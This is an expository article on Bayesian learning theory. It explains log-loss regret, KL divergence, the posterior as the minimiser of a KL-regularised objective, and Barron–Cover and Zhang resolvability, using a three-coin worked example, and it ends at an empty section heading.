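# Bayesian resolvability and KL-based regret bounds for Bayesian learning from sequential data

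## Priors, posteriors, log loss and regret

A Bayesian learner begins with a set of candidate descriptions of the world, each of which assigns probabilities to possible observations, and gives every candidate a starting weight. When an observation arrives, the candidates that gave it a high probability gain weight and the others lose weight.

Theorists often bound a Bayesian learner's regret, which is its extra loss relative to a forecaster who knew the truth from the start. Many of these bounds depend on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Bayesian resolvability is a single number built from KL divergences, and it is small when the prior puts enough mass near the truth.

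### Three coins and one update

A model is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible outcome, for example "each toss of a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, whatever happened before". A model family is a set of models labelled by a parameter θ. Suppose the learner considers only three models of the coin, in which the probability of heads θ is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The prior π is the set of weights the learner gives the models before seeing any data, here one third each.

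Zhang (2006), in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, sets up the general problem in the same way. The learner sees n independent samples from an unknown true density q. (For continuous data, a density plays the role of a probability, and for a coin flip it is the probability.) Every sample comes from the same q and none affects another, so the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its samples. Zhang does not assume that q belongs to the model family.

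Suppose the coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. The likelihood of a model is the probability it assigned to the observed data, which is θ⁷(1−θ)³ for a coin of bias θ. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's prior weight by its likelihood and rescales the results to sum to 1. The new weights are the posterior.

| Bias θ | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior | Posterior ÷ prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
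| 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.000075 | 0.023 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.000977 | 0.298 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.333 | 0.002224 | 0.679 | 2.04 |

The coin with bias 0.7 now has the most weight, but the fair coin keeps nearly 30%. That is reasonable, since a fair coin gives seven or more heads in about 17% of ten-toss runs. The last column shows the factor by which the data multiplied each prior weight. Zhang calls this factor, as a function of the coin, a density with respect to the prior and writes it w. Its average under the prior is always 1. Any reweighting of the prior has this form, and the one given by Bayes' rule minimises a certain trade-off between fitting the data and staying close to the prior.

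To forecast the next toss, the learner averages the three coins' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities: 0.023 × 0.3 + 0.298 × 0.5 + 0.679 × 0.7 = 0.631. This average is the Bayes mixture. No coin in the family has bias 0.631, so the learner's forecast can differ from that of every model it started with.

### Log loss and regret

Log loss is a scoring rule for judging forecasts such as 0.631. It equals −ln p, where p is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. A forecast of 0.7 for heads has a loss of 0.357 nats if the coin lands heads and 1.204 nats if it lands tails. A forecast of 1 for heads has zero loss if the coin lands heads and infinite loss if it lands tails.

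The main argument for log loss is that it rewards honest forecasts, because only the true probability minimises the expected loss. If the true chance of heads is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.611 nats for a forecast of 0.7, 0.693 for 0.5 and 0.765 for 0.9. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) calls rules with this property "strictly proper" and traces the result for log loss to a 1952 paper by Good. Absolute error is not strictly proper. For the same coin, a forecaster who wanted to minimise the expected distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails) would report a 100% chance of heads.

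The squared error that weather forecasters call the Brier score is strictly proper too, so honesty alone does not single out log loss. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Log loss also adds up simply over time. Before any data, the three-coin learner gives the first toss a 0.5 chance of heads. If heads comes up, the posterior shifts and the forecast for a second head rises to 0.553. The product, 0.277, is the probability of two heads in a row under the prior average of the three coins, (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.49)/3. So the sum of the two log losses equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the mixture gave to the whole sequence.

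The same holds for any sequence and any forecaster. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, stress that each probability distribution over sequences yields a step-by-step forecasting strategy, and each such strategy defines a distribution over sequences. Predicting well one step at a time is therefore the same task as assigning the data a high probability overall. The total log loss in bits is also, up to rounding, the length of the shortest compressed file that a code built on those forecasts would produce.

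Regret is a predictor's total log loss minus that of a comparator. On the ten tosses above, the 0.7 coin loses 6.11 nats, the fair coin 6.93 and the 0.3 coin 9.50. The Bayes mixture loses 6.82, so its regret is 0.71 against the 0.7 coin and −0.11 against the fair coin. If the coin was fair, the mixture had a slightly lower loss than the true coin on this run, which can happen by chance on a particular sample but never on average.

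Authors differ over the comparator. Grünwald and Roos measure regret against whichever model in the family fits best in hindsight, here the 0.7 coin. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in the textbook *Information Theory*, also use an average regret, which compares against the true distribution and averages over data drawn from it. They explain why total loss alone is a poor target. If the coin is fair, every forecaster's expected loss is at least ln 2 per toss. A forecaster who always answers "50%" never loses more than that, so minimising the worst-case loss leads to a forecaster who learns nothing from the data. Subtracting the comparator's loss removes the unavoidable part.

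The mixture of the three coins gives any sequence at least a third of the probability that any one coin gives it, so its regret against the best coin is at most ln 3, about 1.10 nats, for any number of tosses. More generally, according to the review of universal prediction in *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025), the forecaster with the smallest worst-case average regret over a family is a Bayes mixture with a suitably chosen prior.

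### KL divergence, and what to use when it is infinite

The KL divergence of a model p from the truth q is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with p when the data come from q:

D(q‖p) = E_q[ln(q(x)/p(x))]

It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q agree. This is the honesty property of log loss in another form, and it follows from the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1 applied to the ratio p/q. For a fair coin q and a model p with bias 0.7,

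D(q‖p) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087 nats.

KL divergences add over independent observations. Ten tosses of a fair coin give, on average, 0.87 nats of evidence against the 0.7 coin. This corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, which is too little to tell the two coins apart reliably. A hundred tosses give 8.7 nats, or a ratio of about 6,000.

The divergence depends on the order of its arguments. If the true coin has bias 0.7 and the model is the fair coin, the divergence is 0.082 instead of 0.087. The gap can be far larger, as Polyanskiy and Wu illustrate with a fair coin and a trick coin that always lands heads. A long run of heads suggests the trick coin but never proves it, and D(trick‖fair) is ln 2, about 0.69 nats. A single tail rules out the trick coin, so D(fair‖trick) is infinite.

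Infinite KL divergences make it harder to prove theorems about posteriors. Suppose the true coin is fair and the prior gives the trick coin any positive weight. With probability 2⁻ⁿ, the first n tosses all land heads, so the trick coin is still in the posterior, and its divergence from the truth is infinite. The expected value of the posterior's average KL divergence is therefore infinite at every sample size, even though a single tail would remove the trick coin permanently. Zhang describes this problem in general form and avoids it by measuring distance from the truth with quantities that stay finite.

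Two such measures recur in the literature. The squared Hellinger distance is the sum over outcomes of (√q(x) − √p(x))², and it lies between 0 and 2. The Rényi divergence of order α is ln(Σ q(x)^α p(x)^(1−α))/(α − 1). It tends to the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and, for α below 1, is infinite only if q and p have no outcome in common. Zhang scales these quantities differently, and his version of the Hellinger measure is twice as large. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that the squared Hellinger distance is at most the Rényi divergence of order ½, which is at most the KL divergence. The three values are 0.0422, 0.0426 and 0.0872 for the fair coin against the 0.7 coin, and 0.59, 0.69 and infinity for the fair coin against the trick coin.

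Hellinger distance is finite even when log loss is infinite. Suppose a coin lands tails with probability one in a thousand, but a model gives tails probability zero. The squared Hellinger distance between the true distribution and the model is about 0.001, yet a forecaster using the model incurs infinite log loss on the first tail. A guarantee in Hellinger distance implies one in log loss only under an extra condition, such as the cap on the ratio q/p that Zhang mentions.

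### What it means for the learner to generalise

A learner is usually said to generalise if what it learned from past data still applies to new data. For a Bayesian learner, this can mean that its total predictive loss is low, that its next prediction is good, or that its posterior is close to the truth. KL-based regret bounds control the total loss directly, but control the other two only under further conditions. The distinction matters in the later cases, from the single coin to neural networks.

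*Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning* (Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, 1994) studies learners that predict yes-or-no labels. It distinguishes the chance of a mistake on the next example, which traces out a learning curve, from the number of mistakes so far. In the three-coin family, a bound on total loss also limits how many individual forecasts can be poor. If the true coin is one of the three, the expected KL divergences of the successive forecasts sum to at most ln 3, so at most 109 tosses can have an expected divergence above 0.01, though the bound does not determine which ones.

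To get a guarantee for one particular toss, a forecaster can average the mixture's forecasts instead of using only the latest. Polyanskiy and Wu show that, for independent data, the expected divergence of the averaged forecast is at most the total expected divergence divided by the number of forecasts, or 0.011 for the hundredth toss. They do not extend that guarantee to dependent data in general, where the next observation may be unlike any before it. They also point out that, even with independent data, the rule that is best for total loss may not be the best for the next prediction.

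A posterior can predict well even when it is wrong about the coin. Suppose the true coin is fair, but the posterior puts half its weight on the 0.3 coin and half on the 0.7 coin. The mixture gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5, so its next prediction is perfect, even though the KL divergence from the true coin to each of the other two is 0.087 nats. The error appears when predicting two tosses, where the mixture gives two heads a probability of 0.29 instead of the true 0.25.

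Conversely, a posterior whose models are close to the truth on average, in KL divergence, must predict the next observation well, because the KL divergence of the average forecast is never more than the average of the models' divergences. How much the posterior itself matters depends partly on how the learner uses it. Haussler and colleagues compare the Bayes predictor, which takes a weighted vote over the whole posterior, with what they call the Gibbs algorithm, which predicts with one model drawn at random from the posterior. On the half-and-half posterior, averaging gives the exact forecast of 0.5, while a learner that drew a single coin would always forecast 0.3 or 0.7.

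## The posterior as the minimiser of KL-regularised regret

The posterior is the reweighting of the prior that best balances fitting the data against staying close to the prior. Regret bounds follow because the optimal value of this trade-off equals the Bayes mixture's total regret on the data.

### The objective

Let w be a density with respect to the prior. Write E_π for an average over models weighted by the prior. The objective is

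J(w) = E_π[w(θ) Σᵢ ln(q(Xᵢ)/p(Xᵢ|θ))] + λ D(wπ‖π)

The sum inside the brackets is the regret of model θ against the truth on the n observations. The fit term averages these regrets with weights w, so it is the expected regret of a forecaster who draws one model at random from w and uses it throughout.

The KL penalty D(wπ‖π) equals E_π[w ln w]. It is zero when w leaves the prior unchanged. If w puts all the weight on a single model k, then w is 1/π_k at that model and zero elsewhere, and the penalty is ln(1/π_k). This is 0.69 nats if the model had prior weight 1/2 and 6.9 nats if it had prior weight 1/1000. The KL weight λ > 0 sets how much improvement in fit offsets one nat of penalty. Zhang divides the whole expression by n, which leaves the minimiser unchanged.

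The learner can minimise J(w) without knowing q, even though q appears in it. The logarithm of the ratio splits into ln q(Xᵢ) − ln p(Xᵢ|θ), and the sum of the ln q(Xᵢ) does not depend on θ. Since w averages to 1, that sum adds the same constant to J(w) for every w. The learner can drop it and minimise the average log loss plus the penalty, which requires only the data, the models and the prior. Theorists keep q in the formula because it makes the minimum a regret.

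### Why the minimiser is the posterior

The proof takes a few lines. Collect the data into a single function of the model, and normalise its exponential:

f(θ) = (1/λ) Σᵢ ln(p(Xᵢ|θ)/q(Xᵢ)),  Z = E_π[e^f],  v(θ) = e^f(θ)/Z

Division by Z makes v average to 1 under the prior, so v is itself a density with respect to the prior. Taking logarithms gives f = ln v + ln Z. The fit term of the objective is −λ E_π[w f], and substituting for f gives

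J(w) = λ E_π[w ln w] − λ E_π[w ln v] − λ ln Z = λ D(wπ‖vπ) − λ ln Z

Only the KL divergence on the right depends on w. It is never negative and is zero only when w = v, so v is the unique minimiser and the minimum is −λ ln Z. The factors of q cancel between e^f and Z, so v is proportional to the product of the p(Xᵢ|θ), each raised to the power 1/λ. When λ = 1, this is Bayes' rule.

The argument requires Z to be positive and finite, so some prior weight must lie on models that assign the data positive probability. A model that assigns the data probability zero has posterior weight zero, as the trick coin does after its first tail.

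Zhang first proves an inequality for an arbitrary function f, E_π[w f] ≤ D(wπ‖π) + ln E_π[e^f], which he calls a well-known convex duality (Proposition 2.1). He then applies it to the log ratios above (Proposition 5.1). The proof of the inequality shows that the gap between its two sides is a KL divergence, so for any w the objective exceeds its minimum by exactly λ times the KL divergence of wπ from the posterior.

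The size of that gap matters in practice because computing the exact posterior often takes too much computation. Practitioners then search only a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, a method known as variational inference. Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025) point out in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* that minimising the objective over this family selects the member with the smallest KL divergence from the exact posterior, without having to compute that posterior.

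### The three coins again

Suppose the true coin is fair and λ = 1. On the ten tosses with seven heads, the regret against the truth is −0.823 for the 0.7 coin, 0 for the fair coin and 2.566 for the 0.3 coin. The 0.7 coin's regret is negative because it happened to fit this run better than the true coin did. The table compares four ways of weighting the three coins.

| Weighting | Fit term | KL penalty | Objective | Excess over the minimum |
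|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior (one third each) | 0.581 | 0 | 0.581 | 0.693 |
| All on the fair coin | 0 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.210 |
| All on the 0.7 coin | −0.823 | 1.099 | 0.276 | 0.387 |
| Posterior (0.023, 0.298, 0.679) | −0.500 | 0.388 | −0.112 | 0 |

The prior incurs no penalty, but a third of its weight is on the 0.3 coin, which fits the data badly. Putting all the weight on the 0.7 coin gives the best fit but also the largest penalty, ln 3. The posterior fits 0.32 nats worse than that, but its penalty is 0.71 nats smaller. The last column agrees with the proof, since the KL divergence from "all on the 0.7 coin" to the posterior is ln(1/0.679), or 0.387.

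If the true coin had bias 0.7 instead, every entry in the objective column would rise by 0.823 and the ranking would stay the same.

A learner that had to commit to one coin would choose the 0.7 coin, which has the lowest objective of the three. This is the minimum description length (MDL) method, which selects the model k with the smallest total log loss plus λ ln(1/π_k). At λ = 1, this sum is the length of a message that first identifies the model and then encodes the data with it. In Zhang's framework, MDL minimises the same objective as Bayes' rule, but only over weightings that put all their weight on one model.

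### The KL weight and tempered posteriors

For λ greater than 1, the minimiser is a tempered posterior, which raises each likelihood to the power 1/λ and so counts each observation as 1/λ of an observation. With λ = 2, the ten tosses count as five, and the coins end with weights 0.099, 0.359 and 0.542. The objective at λ = 2, which doubles the KL penalty, is 0.148 for this tempered posterior and 0.277 for the ordinary one.

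The weight on the 0.7 coin is 0.84 at λ = ½, 0.68 at λ = 1, 0.54 at λ = 2 and 0.38 at λ = 10. As λ tends to zero, all the weight moves to the model that fits best, and as λ grows the minimiser approaches the prior. A λ above 1 gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does, which can protect against overfitting when the prior covers so many models that some fit the sample by chance.

Conventions for this weight vary. Zhang labels the tempered posterior by γ = 1/λ. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) uses the average loss instead of the total and divides the penalty by its own λ, which corresponds to n/λ in the notation here. It calls the minimiser a Gibbs posterior and allows losses other than log loss. Any function that scores models on data can replace the summed log ratios, because the proof does not require f to come from probabilities.

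### The minimum is the mixture's total regret

At λ = 1 the minimum is −ln Z, where Z is the prior average of the likelihoods divided by the truth's likelihood. That prior average is the probability the Bayes mixture assigns to the whole sequence, so the minimum is the mixture's regret against the truth.

The two-toss example showed that the losses of the learner's successive forecasts add up to its log loss on the whole sequence. To show this for n observations, let m_t be the prior average of the likelihoods of the first t observations, with m₀ = 1. After t − 1 observations, the posterior weight of model θ is its prior weight times its likelihood so far, divided by m_{t−1}. The learner forecasts the next observation by averaging the models' forecasts with these weights, so it gives x_t probability m_t/m_{t−1}. When all n ratios are multiplied, the intermediate terms cancel and leave m_n,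 so the total loss is −ln m_n. Haussler and Barron (1992), in *How Well do Bayes Methods Work for On-Line Prediction of {±1} values?*, interpret this loss as the information gained by seeing the sequence.

Because of the cancellation, the total loss in the three-coin family does not depend on the order of the tosses, although the individual losses do. If the seven heads come first, the learner gives the eighth toss a 32% chance of tails and loses 1.14 nats when tails appears. If the three tails come first, it gives the fourth toss a 37% chance of heads and loses 0.99 nats when heads appears. The ten losses sum to 6.82 nats in both cases.

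The minimiser, the final posterior, is available only after all ten tosses. A forecaster who could draw a coin from it beforehand and use that coin on every toss would have an expected loss of 6.43 nats, 0.39 less than the mixture's. This difference equals the KL penalty in the posterior's row of the table, so the penalty measures the extra loss the learner incurs by having to find out from the tosses which coins fit.

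At other values of λ the minimum is −λ ln Z, which telescopes in the same way. Ohn (2026), in *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors*, writes η for 1/λ and gives each round the loss −(1/η) ln of the posterior average of e^(−η × loss). These round losses sum to −(1/η) ln of a single prior average. With log loss and λ above 1, each is at least the log loss of the averaged forecast, because the average of a set of probabilities is at least the λ-th power of the average of their λ-th roots. A learner who averages forecasts under the tempered posterior therefore has a total regret of at most −λ ln Z. For the coins at λ = 2, its total loss on the ten tosses is at most 7.08 nats in any order.

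Telescoping requires the exact posterior at every round. An approximate posterior adds an error to each forecast, and these errors can accumulate even if the final approximation is good. Ohn bounds the resulting extra regret when the data have a fixed target parameter and the forecasts satisfy a smoothness condition. The extra regret depends on the distance from the approximation to the exact posterior multiplied by the distance from the exact posterior to the target, plus the square of the first distance. Approximation errors therefore add less regret as the exact posterior narrows. In linear models that meet Ohn's convexity conditions, an approximate sampling algorithm keeps the regret logarithmic in the number of rounds.

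### A bound that holds for every sequence

Since −ln Z is the minimum, no w gives a smaller value of the objective at λ = 1. Cancelling the truth's loss on both sides leaves a statement about the mixture and the models alone:

(mixture's total loss) ≤ (w-average of the models' total losses) + D(wπ‖π)

The inequality holds for every data sequence, including one that an adversary chose to hurt the learner, with no assumption about how the data are distributed. Kakade and Ng, in *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms*, prove that the mixture's regret against w equals the KL divergence of w from the prior minus the KL divergence of w from the posterior. Dropping the subtracted term gives the bound.

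For a single model θ in a countable list, the exact form is especially simple. The regret against θ is the logarithm of its posterior weight divided by its prior weight. On the ten tosses, the data multiplied the weight of the 0.7 coin by 2.04, and ln 2.04 is 0.71, the regret found earlier by adding up losses. Since a posterior weight cannot exceed 1, the regret against θ is at most

ln(1/π(θ))

Like the bound of ln 3 for the three coins, this number does not grow with n. A learner with a million models and equal prior weights has a regret of at most 13.8 nats against the best of them, whether it has seen a thousand observations or a billion. The list of models can also be infinite. If the k-th model has prior weight 2^(−k), the regret against it is at most 0.69k nats, so the learner sets the bound for each model in advance by choosing the prior.

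Haussler and Barron credit the observation to a 1988 paper by DeSantis, Markowsky and Wegman, but suspect it was already a folk theorem among statisticians and information theorists. They compare the learner with an "omniscient scientist" who knows in advance which model will fit best. In their main example, each label is a fixed yes-or-no function of an input, but noise flips it with a known probability. The scientist's loss grows in proportion to n because nobody can predict the noise. The learner's additional loss is at most the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, so it becomes a smaller share of the total loss as the data accumulate.

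The bound can be nearly exact. If the three-coin learner sees ten heads in a row, its regret against the 0.7 coin is 1.064 nats, and after twenty heads it is 1.097, just below the bound of ln 3 ≈ 1.099. On less extreme data, the subtracted term that the inequality discards is larger, so the regret falls further below the bound. *Information from coincidences* (2026) attributes the large gap between realistic regret and worst-case bounds to this term.

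### Families with a continuum of models

If the prior is a continuous density over a parameter, every single value of the parameter has prior weight zero and ln(1/π(θ)) is infinite. The bound still works, because w can spread its weight over a neighbourhood of good models. Suppose N is a set of models whose total log loss is within nr of the best model's loss. Let w be the prior restricted to N and rescaled. Its KL divergence from the prior is ln(1/π(N)), so the mixture's regret against the best model is at most

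nr + ln(1/π(N))

Haussler and Barron derive this bound directly from the mixture's likelihood, then choose r to minimise it. If the prior weight of N is at least a constant times r^k for small r, the regret grows like k ln n. In a smooth family with d parameters, log loss usually rises with the square of the distance from the best fit. N then has a width of about √r in each direction and a prior weight of about r^(d/2), so the regret grows like (d/2) ln n.

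Kakade and Ng work this out for regression, where each observation is an output y with a d-dimensional input of length at most 1, and each model's forecast of y depends only on a weighted sum of the inputs. The prior over the weights is Gaussian with mean zero and variance ν² in each direction. They take w to be a narrow Gaussian with variance ε² around an arbitrary weight vector θ*. A wider Gaussian fits the data worse, by at most cnε²/2 nats, where c bounds the curvature of the log loss. A narrower one has a larger KL divergence from the prior. Balancing the two costs gives, for every sequence,

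regret against θ* ≤ ‖θ*‖²/(2ν²) + (d/2) ln(1 + cnν²/d)

With ten inputs, c = ν = 1 and a θ* of length 1, the bound is 23.6 nats after a thousand observations and 35.0 after ten thousand. Kakade and Ng also show that, for linear regression with Gaussian noise, no forecaster can improve on the logarithmic term in the worst case when the comparison adds the same penalty on the length of θ*.

Averaging over the posterior is essential here. Ridge regression forecasts with the single most probable weight vector, and its squared error can exceed that of the best fixed weight vector by an amount proportional to the number of observations. In Kakade and Ng's example, a single input variable equals 1/√n for n observations with output 1, then equals 1 for a final observation with output 0. With half the squared error as the loss, the best fixed weight has a total loss of about n/4 and ridge regression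 about 3n/8. The Bayesian forecast incurs less log loss on the final observation because the earlier small inputs left the weight uncertain, so its predictive distribution widens when the large input arrives.

*Worst-Case Bounds for Gaussian Process Models* (Kakade, Seeger and Foster, 2005) extends such guarantees to priors over functions with infinitely many parameters.

### The online-learning line

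Researchers in online learning arrived at the same bounds while studying prediction with expert advice. In that setting, the learner sees the forecasts of arbitrary "experts" before making its own, with no assumptions about how the outcomes are generated. Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm, from 1990, keeps a weight for each expert and reduces it exponentially in the expert's loss. Dawid and Vovk (2009) state in *Jeffreys's law for general games of prediction* that the learner's total loss is at most that of expert k plus C ln(1/p_k), where p_k is the expert's initial weight and C depends on the loss function. Under log loss the algorithm reduces to Bayes' rule and C is 1. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) traces that reduction to a 2001 paper by Vovk. Vovk's *Competitive On-Line Linear Regression* describes the scheme of DeSantis and colleagues as a special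 case of the Aggregating Algorithm.

The guarantee depends on a property of the loss function that Dawid and Vovk call perfect mixability. For some η > 0, the learner must always be able to find one forecast whose loss, whatever the outcome, is at most −(1/η) ln of the weighted average of e^(−η × loss) over the experts. Log loss has this property with η = 1, because e^(−loss) is the probability an expert gave the outcome, and a weighted average of probability forecasts is another probability forecast. Squared error has it too when outcomes are bounded. Vovk uses this to build a linear regression method for outcomes and inputs between −1 and 1. Its total squared error exceeds that of the best weight vector of length at most 1 by no more than d ln(n + 1) + 1.

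Absolute error lacks the property. Dawid and Vovk consider fair random bits and two experts, one who always answers 0 and one who always answers 1. Every forecaster has an expected total error of n/2, but the better of the two experts has a total error that is lower by about √(n/(2π)) on average. This gap is about 4 after 100 bits and 40 after 10,000, so no regret bound that stays constant in n is possible.

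*On Bayesian Bounds* (Banerjee, 2006) derives much of this theory from one inequality, the duality in Zhang's Proposition 2.1. The log-loss bound follows directly. For arbitrary losses between 0 and 1, the inequality and a short convexity argument give a bound with a multiplier on the comparator's loss. In one setting of the algorithm, the learner's loss is at most 1.39 times the comparator's plus twice the KL divergence. With an additional argument about random samples, the inequality also yields PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit a randomised classifier's error on new data in terms of its error on the sample and its KL divergence from the prior.

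### Earlier forms, and why the penalty is KL

The identity is much older than its use in machine learning. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) cites a theorem in Gibbs's 1902 book on statistical mechanics and presents it as the dual of a lemma by the probabilists Donsker and Varadhan, who worked on the problem in the 1970s. In physics, the fit term is an average energy, the KL penalty corresponds to a negative entropy, and the minimum is a free energy. Singh and colleagues note that Kullback set the finite case as an exercise in 1959 and that Zellner rediscovered the formula in statistics in 1988.

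The duality holds in both directions. For fixed f, the maximum of E_π[w f] − D(wπ‖π) over w is ln E_π[e^f], and this maximisation produces the posterior. For fixed w, the maximum of E_π[w f] − ln E_π[e^f] over f is D(wπ‖π). Banerjee concludes from the second form that the inequality cannot be tightened in general, since for every w some f makes it an equality.

Other penalties could also keep w close to the prior, but *The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry* (Sklaviadis, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to choose KL. First, the bound by −ln Z is sharp only for the KL penalty. Second, among f-divergences, which are penalties that average a convex function of w over the prior, only KL makes updating sequentially coherent. This means that updating on five tosses and then on five more, with the first result as the new prior, gives the same weights as updating on all ten at once.

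Replacing KL with the squared penalty E_π[(w − 1)²] makes sequential updates disagree with a single update on all the data. As long as no weight reaches zero, the minimiser multiplies each prior weight by 1 minus a multiple of the model's excess loss. Two such updates give a factor of the form (1 − a)(1 − b), while a single update gives 1 − a − b. Under KL the factors are exponentials, whose product is the exponential of the sum, so the two procedures agree.

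KL becomes infinite when w puts weight where the prior has none, which rules out some useful families of approximate posteriors. Sklaviadis and colleagues construct a different class of penalties for which losses still add up over time, although in a transformed version of the weights.

### Data that depend on the past

Neither the proof nor the bound requires independent observations. Independence was used only to write a model's likelihood as a product of p(Xᵢ|θ). For a sequence with memory, each factor becomes p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}, θ), the model's conditional probability of the next observation given the earlier ones, and q(x_t) becomes the true conditional probability. The product of the factors is still the probability of the whole sequence, and every step above still holds. Haussler and Barron allow each model to be an arbitrary joint distribution over the outcomes.

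Suppose the learner adds a fourth model to the three coins, a "sticky" coin whose first toss is fair and which then repeats its previous result with probability 0.8. All four models have prior weight one quarter. Seven heads followed by three tails contain eight repeats and one switch. The sticky coin gives this sequence a probability of 0.0168, over seven times that of the 0.7 coin, and ends with 84% of the weight. The mixture's regret against the sticky coin is ln(4 × 0.837), or 1.21 nats, below the bound of ln 4, or 1.39. If the same ten results arrive as heads, heads, tails, repeated three times, and then a final head, the sticky coin ends with 0.5% of the weight. The order of the tosses now affects the posterior, but the bound is the same for both sequences.

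The forecasts may also depend on side information that changes from round to round. In Ohn's setting, each round's loss function can depend on everything that happened before it, including inputs that earlier results helped to determine.

Haussler and Barron assume that the learner's actions do not affect later outcomes, and they remark that their theory suits weather forecasting better than learning to fly an aeroplane. If a forecaster's choices do change the data, the bound still holds for the sequence that occurred, but a model's loss on that sequence no longer measures how well a learner would have done by following the model from the start. Reinforcement learning, in which the learner's actions affect what it observes, therefore needs its own version of the identity, with a different definition of regret.

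## How resolvability is defined and bounded

The mixture's regret equals the minimum of the KL-penalised objective on data the learner has already seen. We can bound the regret before any data arrive by replacing each model's regret on the sample with its expected value, which is n times the model's KL divergence from the truth. The minimum of this new objective, divided by n, is the resolvability.

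### The index of resolvability

Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, introduced the idea for learners who choose one model from a countable list. If model k has density p_k and prior weight π_k, the index of resolvability is

min_k [D(q‖p_k) + (λ/n) ln(1/π_k)]

The divergence is the loss per observation from using an imperfect model. The penalty is the cost of singling that model out, spread over n observations. Barron and Cover wrote the penalty as a description length divided by n, which is the same thing at λ = 1 if a model of prior weight π_k takes ln(1/π_k) nats to describe. (The formula in the original paper's introduction has a misplaced bracket that puts the divergence in the denominator. Barron and Cover corrected it four months later.)

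Suppose the models are normal distributions with variance 1 and an unknown mean between 0 and 1. The KL divergence between two of them is half the squared difference of their means. The list of possible means consists of a sequence of grids, where the j-th grid contains the midpoints of 2ʲ equal cells of the interval. The j-th grid has a total weight of 2⁻ʲ, split evenly over its midpoints, so each mean on it has weight 4⁻ʲ and a penalty of 1.386j nats. If the true mean is 0.3, the best model on the list depends on the sample size. The table shows total nats at λ = 1, with every quantity multiplied by n.

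| n | Best mean | Total divergence | Penalty | n × index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.39 | 2.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.3125 | 0.78 | 4.16 | 4.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.296875 | 0.49 | 6.93 | 7.42 |

With a thousand observations, a mean more precise than 0.25 would add more to the description length than it would take off the fit error. With a hundred thousand, a description five times as long reduces the fit error by enough to offset the extra length. The index of resolvability, the last column divided by n, falls from 0.0026 to 0.00007.

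Barron and Cover proved that the index bounds two quantities, one of which is the redundancy of MDL's two-part message, meaning its expected extra length compared with a code built on the truth. The shortest message is never longer than the message that uses a particular model k, so the same holds for their expected lengths. At λ = 1 the message for model k has an expected excess of nD(q‖p_k) + ln(1/π_k), and minimising this over k gives the bound of n times the index.

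The index also limits how far the selected model is from the truth, provided λ is above 1. Barron and Cover showed that the squared Hellinger distance shrinks at least as fast as the index. Zhang turned this into a bound for every sample size. At λ = 2, a case he credits to Barron and Jonathan Li, the expected squared Hellinger distance is at most the index. For the list of normal means and a thousand observations, this bound is 0.0040.

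### From a list to a prior

A grid is an awkward way to describe a continuum of means, because the choice of grid is arbitrary and the true mean usually falls between two grid points. A Bayesian learner can avoid the grid by spreading weight over a neighbourhood instead of choosing one model.

The Bayesian work began before the index of resolvability was named. In *Are Bayes Rules Consistent in Information?* (1987), Barron estimated the unknown density by averaging the models' densities over the posterior. Haussler and Barron cite that paper for the continuous case of the prior-mass bound below. Barron returned to the performance of Bayes methods and the choice of priors in a 1998 paper. In *Information Theory, Probability and Statistical Learning*, Klusowski, Kontoyiannis and Rush name it among the sources of a 1999 theory by Barron, Schervish and Wasserman of when posteriors concentrate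 around the true distribution.

Zhang's 2006 definition allows every reweighting w of the prior. The Bayesian resolvability is

r(λ, n) = inf_w {E_π[w(θ) D(q‖p_θ)] + (λ/n) D(wπ‖π)}

where "inf" denotes the smallest value over all w. The same quantity has a closed form:

r(λ, n) = −(λ/n) ln E_π[exp(−(n/λ) D(q‖p_θ))]

The two agree by the argument that produced the posterior, which works for any function f of the model. Here f(θ) is −(n/λ) D(q‖p_θ) in place of the observed log ratios, and the minimising w is proportional to e^f:

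w(θ) ∝ exp(−(n/λ) D(q‖p_θ))

This w is the posterior the learner would hold if every model's regret equalled its expected value. For the normal family with a uniform prior on the interval from 0 to 1 and λ = 1, w is very nearly normal, centred on the true mean with standard deviation 1/√n. The actual posterior has the same width but is centred on the sample mean.

Models with infinite divergence contribute zero to the closed form, since exp(−∞) = 0. The resolvability therefore stays finite even when the prior includes the trick coin, which makes the posterior's expected KL divergence infinite.

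If w must put all its weight on one model, the definition reduces to the index of resolvability, so for the same prior r is never larger than the index. On the list of normal means, n × r is 2.31, 4.65 and 7.11 nats at the three sample sizes, about 0.3 below n × index each time. Under the uniform prior it is 2.53, 3.69 and 4.84 nats, which is lower than for the list at the two larger sample sizes. Each tenfold increase in n adds 1.15 nats under the uniform prior and roughly twice that for the list, which puts weight on coarse grids that are useless when the sample is large.

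Zhang relates the penalty to an older measure of complexity, the ε-entropy, which is the logarithm of the number N of models it takes to cover a family to precision ε. If the prior gives those N models equal weight, the penalty for choosing any one of them is exactly ln N. Unequal weights lower the penalty in some regions of the family and raise it in others, whereas the ε-entropy is a single value for the whole family.

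### Prior mass near the truth

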